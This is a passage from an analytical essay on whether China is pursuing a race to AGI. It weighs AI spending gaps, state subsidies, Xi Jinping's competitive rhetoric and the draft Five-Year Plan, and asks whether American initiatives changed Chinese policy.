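Estimates also show a large gap in spending. Luong cites one that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on capital investments in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. A Bank of America estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion, which is much higher but still well below the American one. The most computing-intensive American model in Luong's comparison for 2025, xAI's Grok 4, took about 33 times as much computation to train as its Chinese counterpart, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

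These numbers show that China was not keeping up in a race to build the largest models, but not whether it wanted to. Under American export controls, it might have spent a similar amount whether it was desperate to reach AGI or preferred useful applications. Froman left open whether China had taken a different course "by choice or by necessity", and so did Luong.

A better test would be how China uses any additional chips. If companies and planners use most of them for factories, hospitals and public services, Lu's account will look right. If they use most of them for a few huge training runs, the emphasis on applications will look more like a way of coping with scarcity. The draft Five-Year Plan includes a study of whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so Beijing has at least kept open the option of huge training runs.

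#### Companies and state money

Some Chinese developers share the American goal of creating AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that this is his aim, as Costigan noted in DigiChina. This complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that American companies are really racing one another and using the "spectre" of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

A company's ambition is not government policy in either country, and OpenAI and its competitors lead the effort in the United States. Anyone who counts Altman's aims as evidence of an American race should therefore count Liang's as evidence of a Chinese one. The two governments differ in what they encourage. In Costigan's view, Beijing has let companies discuss AGI while making clear that pursuing it should not become China's only approach to AI.

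State support for AI is large, but it is little evidence of whether China aims to reach AGI first. According to Luong, three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, and Beijing also subsidises people and companies that use AI models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reported in DigiChina that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025, but these loans went to technology companies in general. Cheap power can help train a frontier model or run a factory's inspection system, and subsidising users makes more sense as a way to spread AI than to reach AGI first.

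#### The language of winning

Xi Jinping has nevertheless talked about AI as something to win. On 25 April 2025 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, he said China had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "seize the lead and win the advantage" in AI. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an introduction and translation, summarises this as a call for Chinese superiority.

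Xi was speaking to policymakers and far outranks Guo Jiakun, so Guo's mild answer three months later about the US AI Action Plan is a poor guide to how competitive the leadership is.

The draft Five-Year Plan also uses competitive language. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 references to AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan, and found military metaphors and the phrase "fierce international competition". He argued in DigiChina that the Chinese and American strategies are strikingly similar in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition and trying to speed up its use. The largest difference he saw was the Chinese state's much greater role.

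Chinese leaders have accepted that there is a race in AI, but they have not publicly accepted the American view that whoever builds AGI first will win it. Xi told officials to focus on applications and concentrate their efforts on chips and basic software. He did not say that the advantage would go to whoever built AGI first. Chinese planners likewise want to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

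### Did American declarations change Chinese policy?

AI Plus was already under way before the US AI Action Plan, so it was not a reply, although it came out 34 days after the US plan. Beijing's city government was already carrying out a national "AI+" strategy in its plan for 2024–2025. The central government reaffirmed the initiative in its March 2025 work report, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* (2025). In April, on the same day as the study session and three months before the White House published its plan, a Politburo meeting on the economy called for officials to speed up the initiative, Xinhua reported.

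US restrictions had a clearer effect than US declarations. Triolo noted that Chinese officials wrote the previous Five-Year Plan before Washington's broad chip controls of 2022 to 2025, and that the new plan focuses much more on securing critical technologies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought the controls explained the new plan's efforts to get more out of the chips China already has, by linking data centres into a national network and sending work to those with spare capacity.

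The declarations were more useful as arguments for the state coordination that Chinese planners already favoured, and the CCID analyst and the Academy researchers had used them that way. No evidence has emerged that Chinese officials adopted any budget, law or target because of the Manhattan Project proposal or Stargate.

The reference to AGI in the draft Five-Year Plan is a possible exception, because it followed all three American initiatives. The drafters may have wanted to show that China was not ignoring a goal Americans took so seriously. But the Politburo had already told officials to pay attention to AGI in April 2023, nineteen months before the commission's proposal.

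An American success might change Chinese policy far more than these declarations did. Gwern thought that if the United States built AGI and displayed it publicly, Xi would realise how badly he had misjudged the situation, declare a national emergency and start a Chinese programme at once. That is speculation, but it points to a weakness in the commission's plan, since winning the race the commissioners imagined could lead China to start the programme they had feared.
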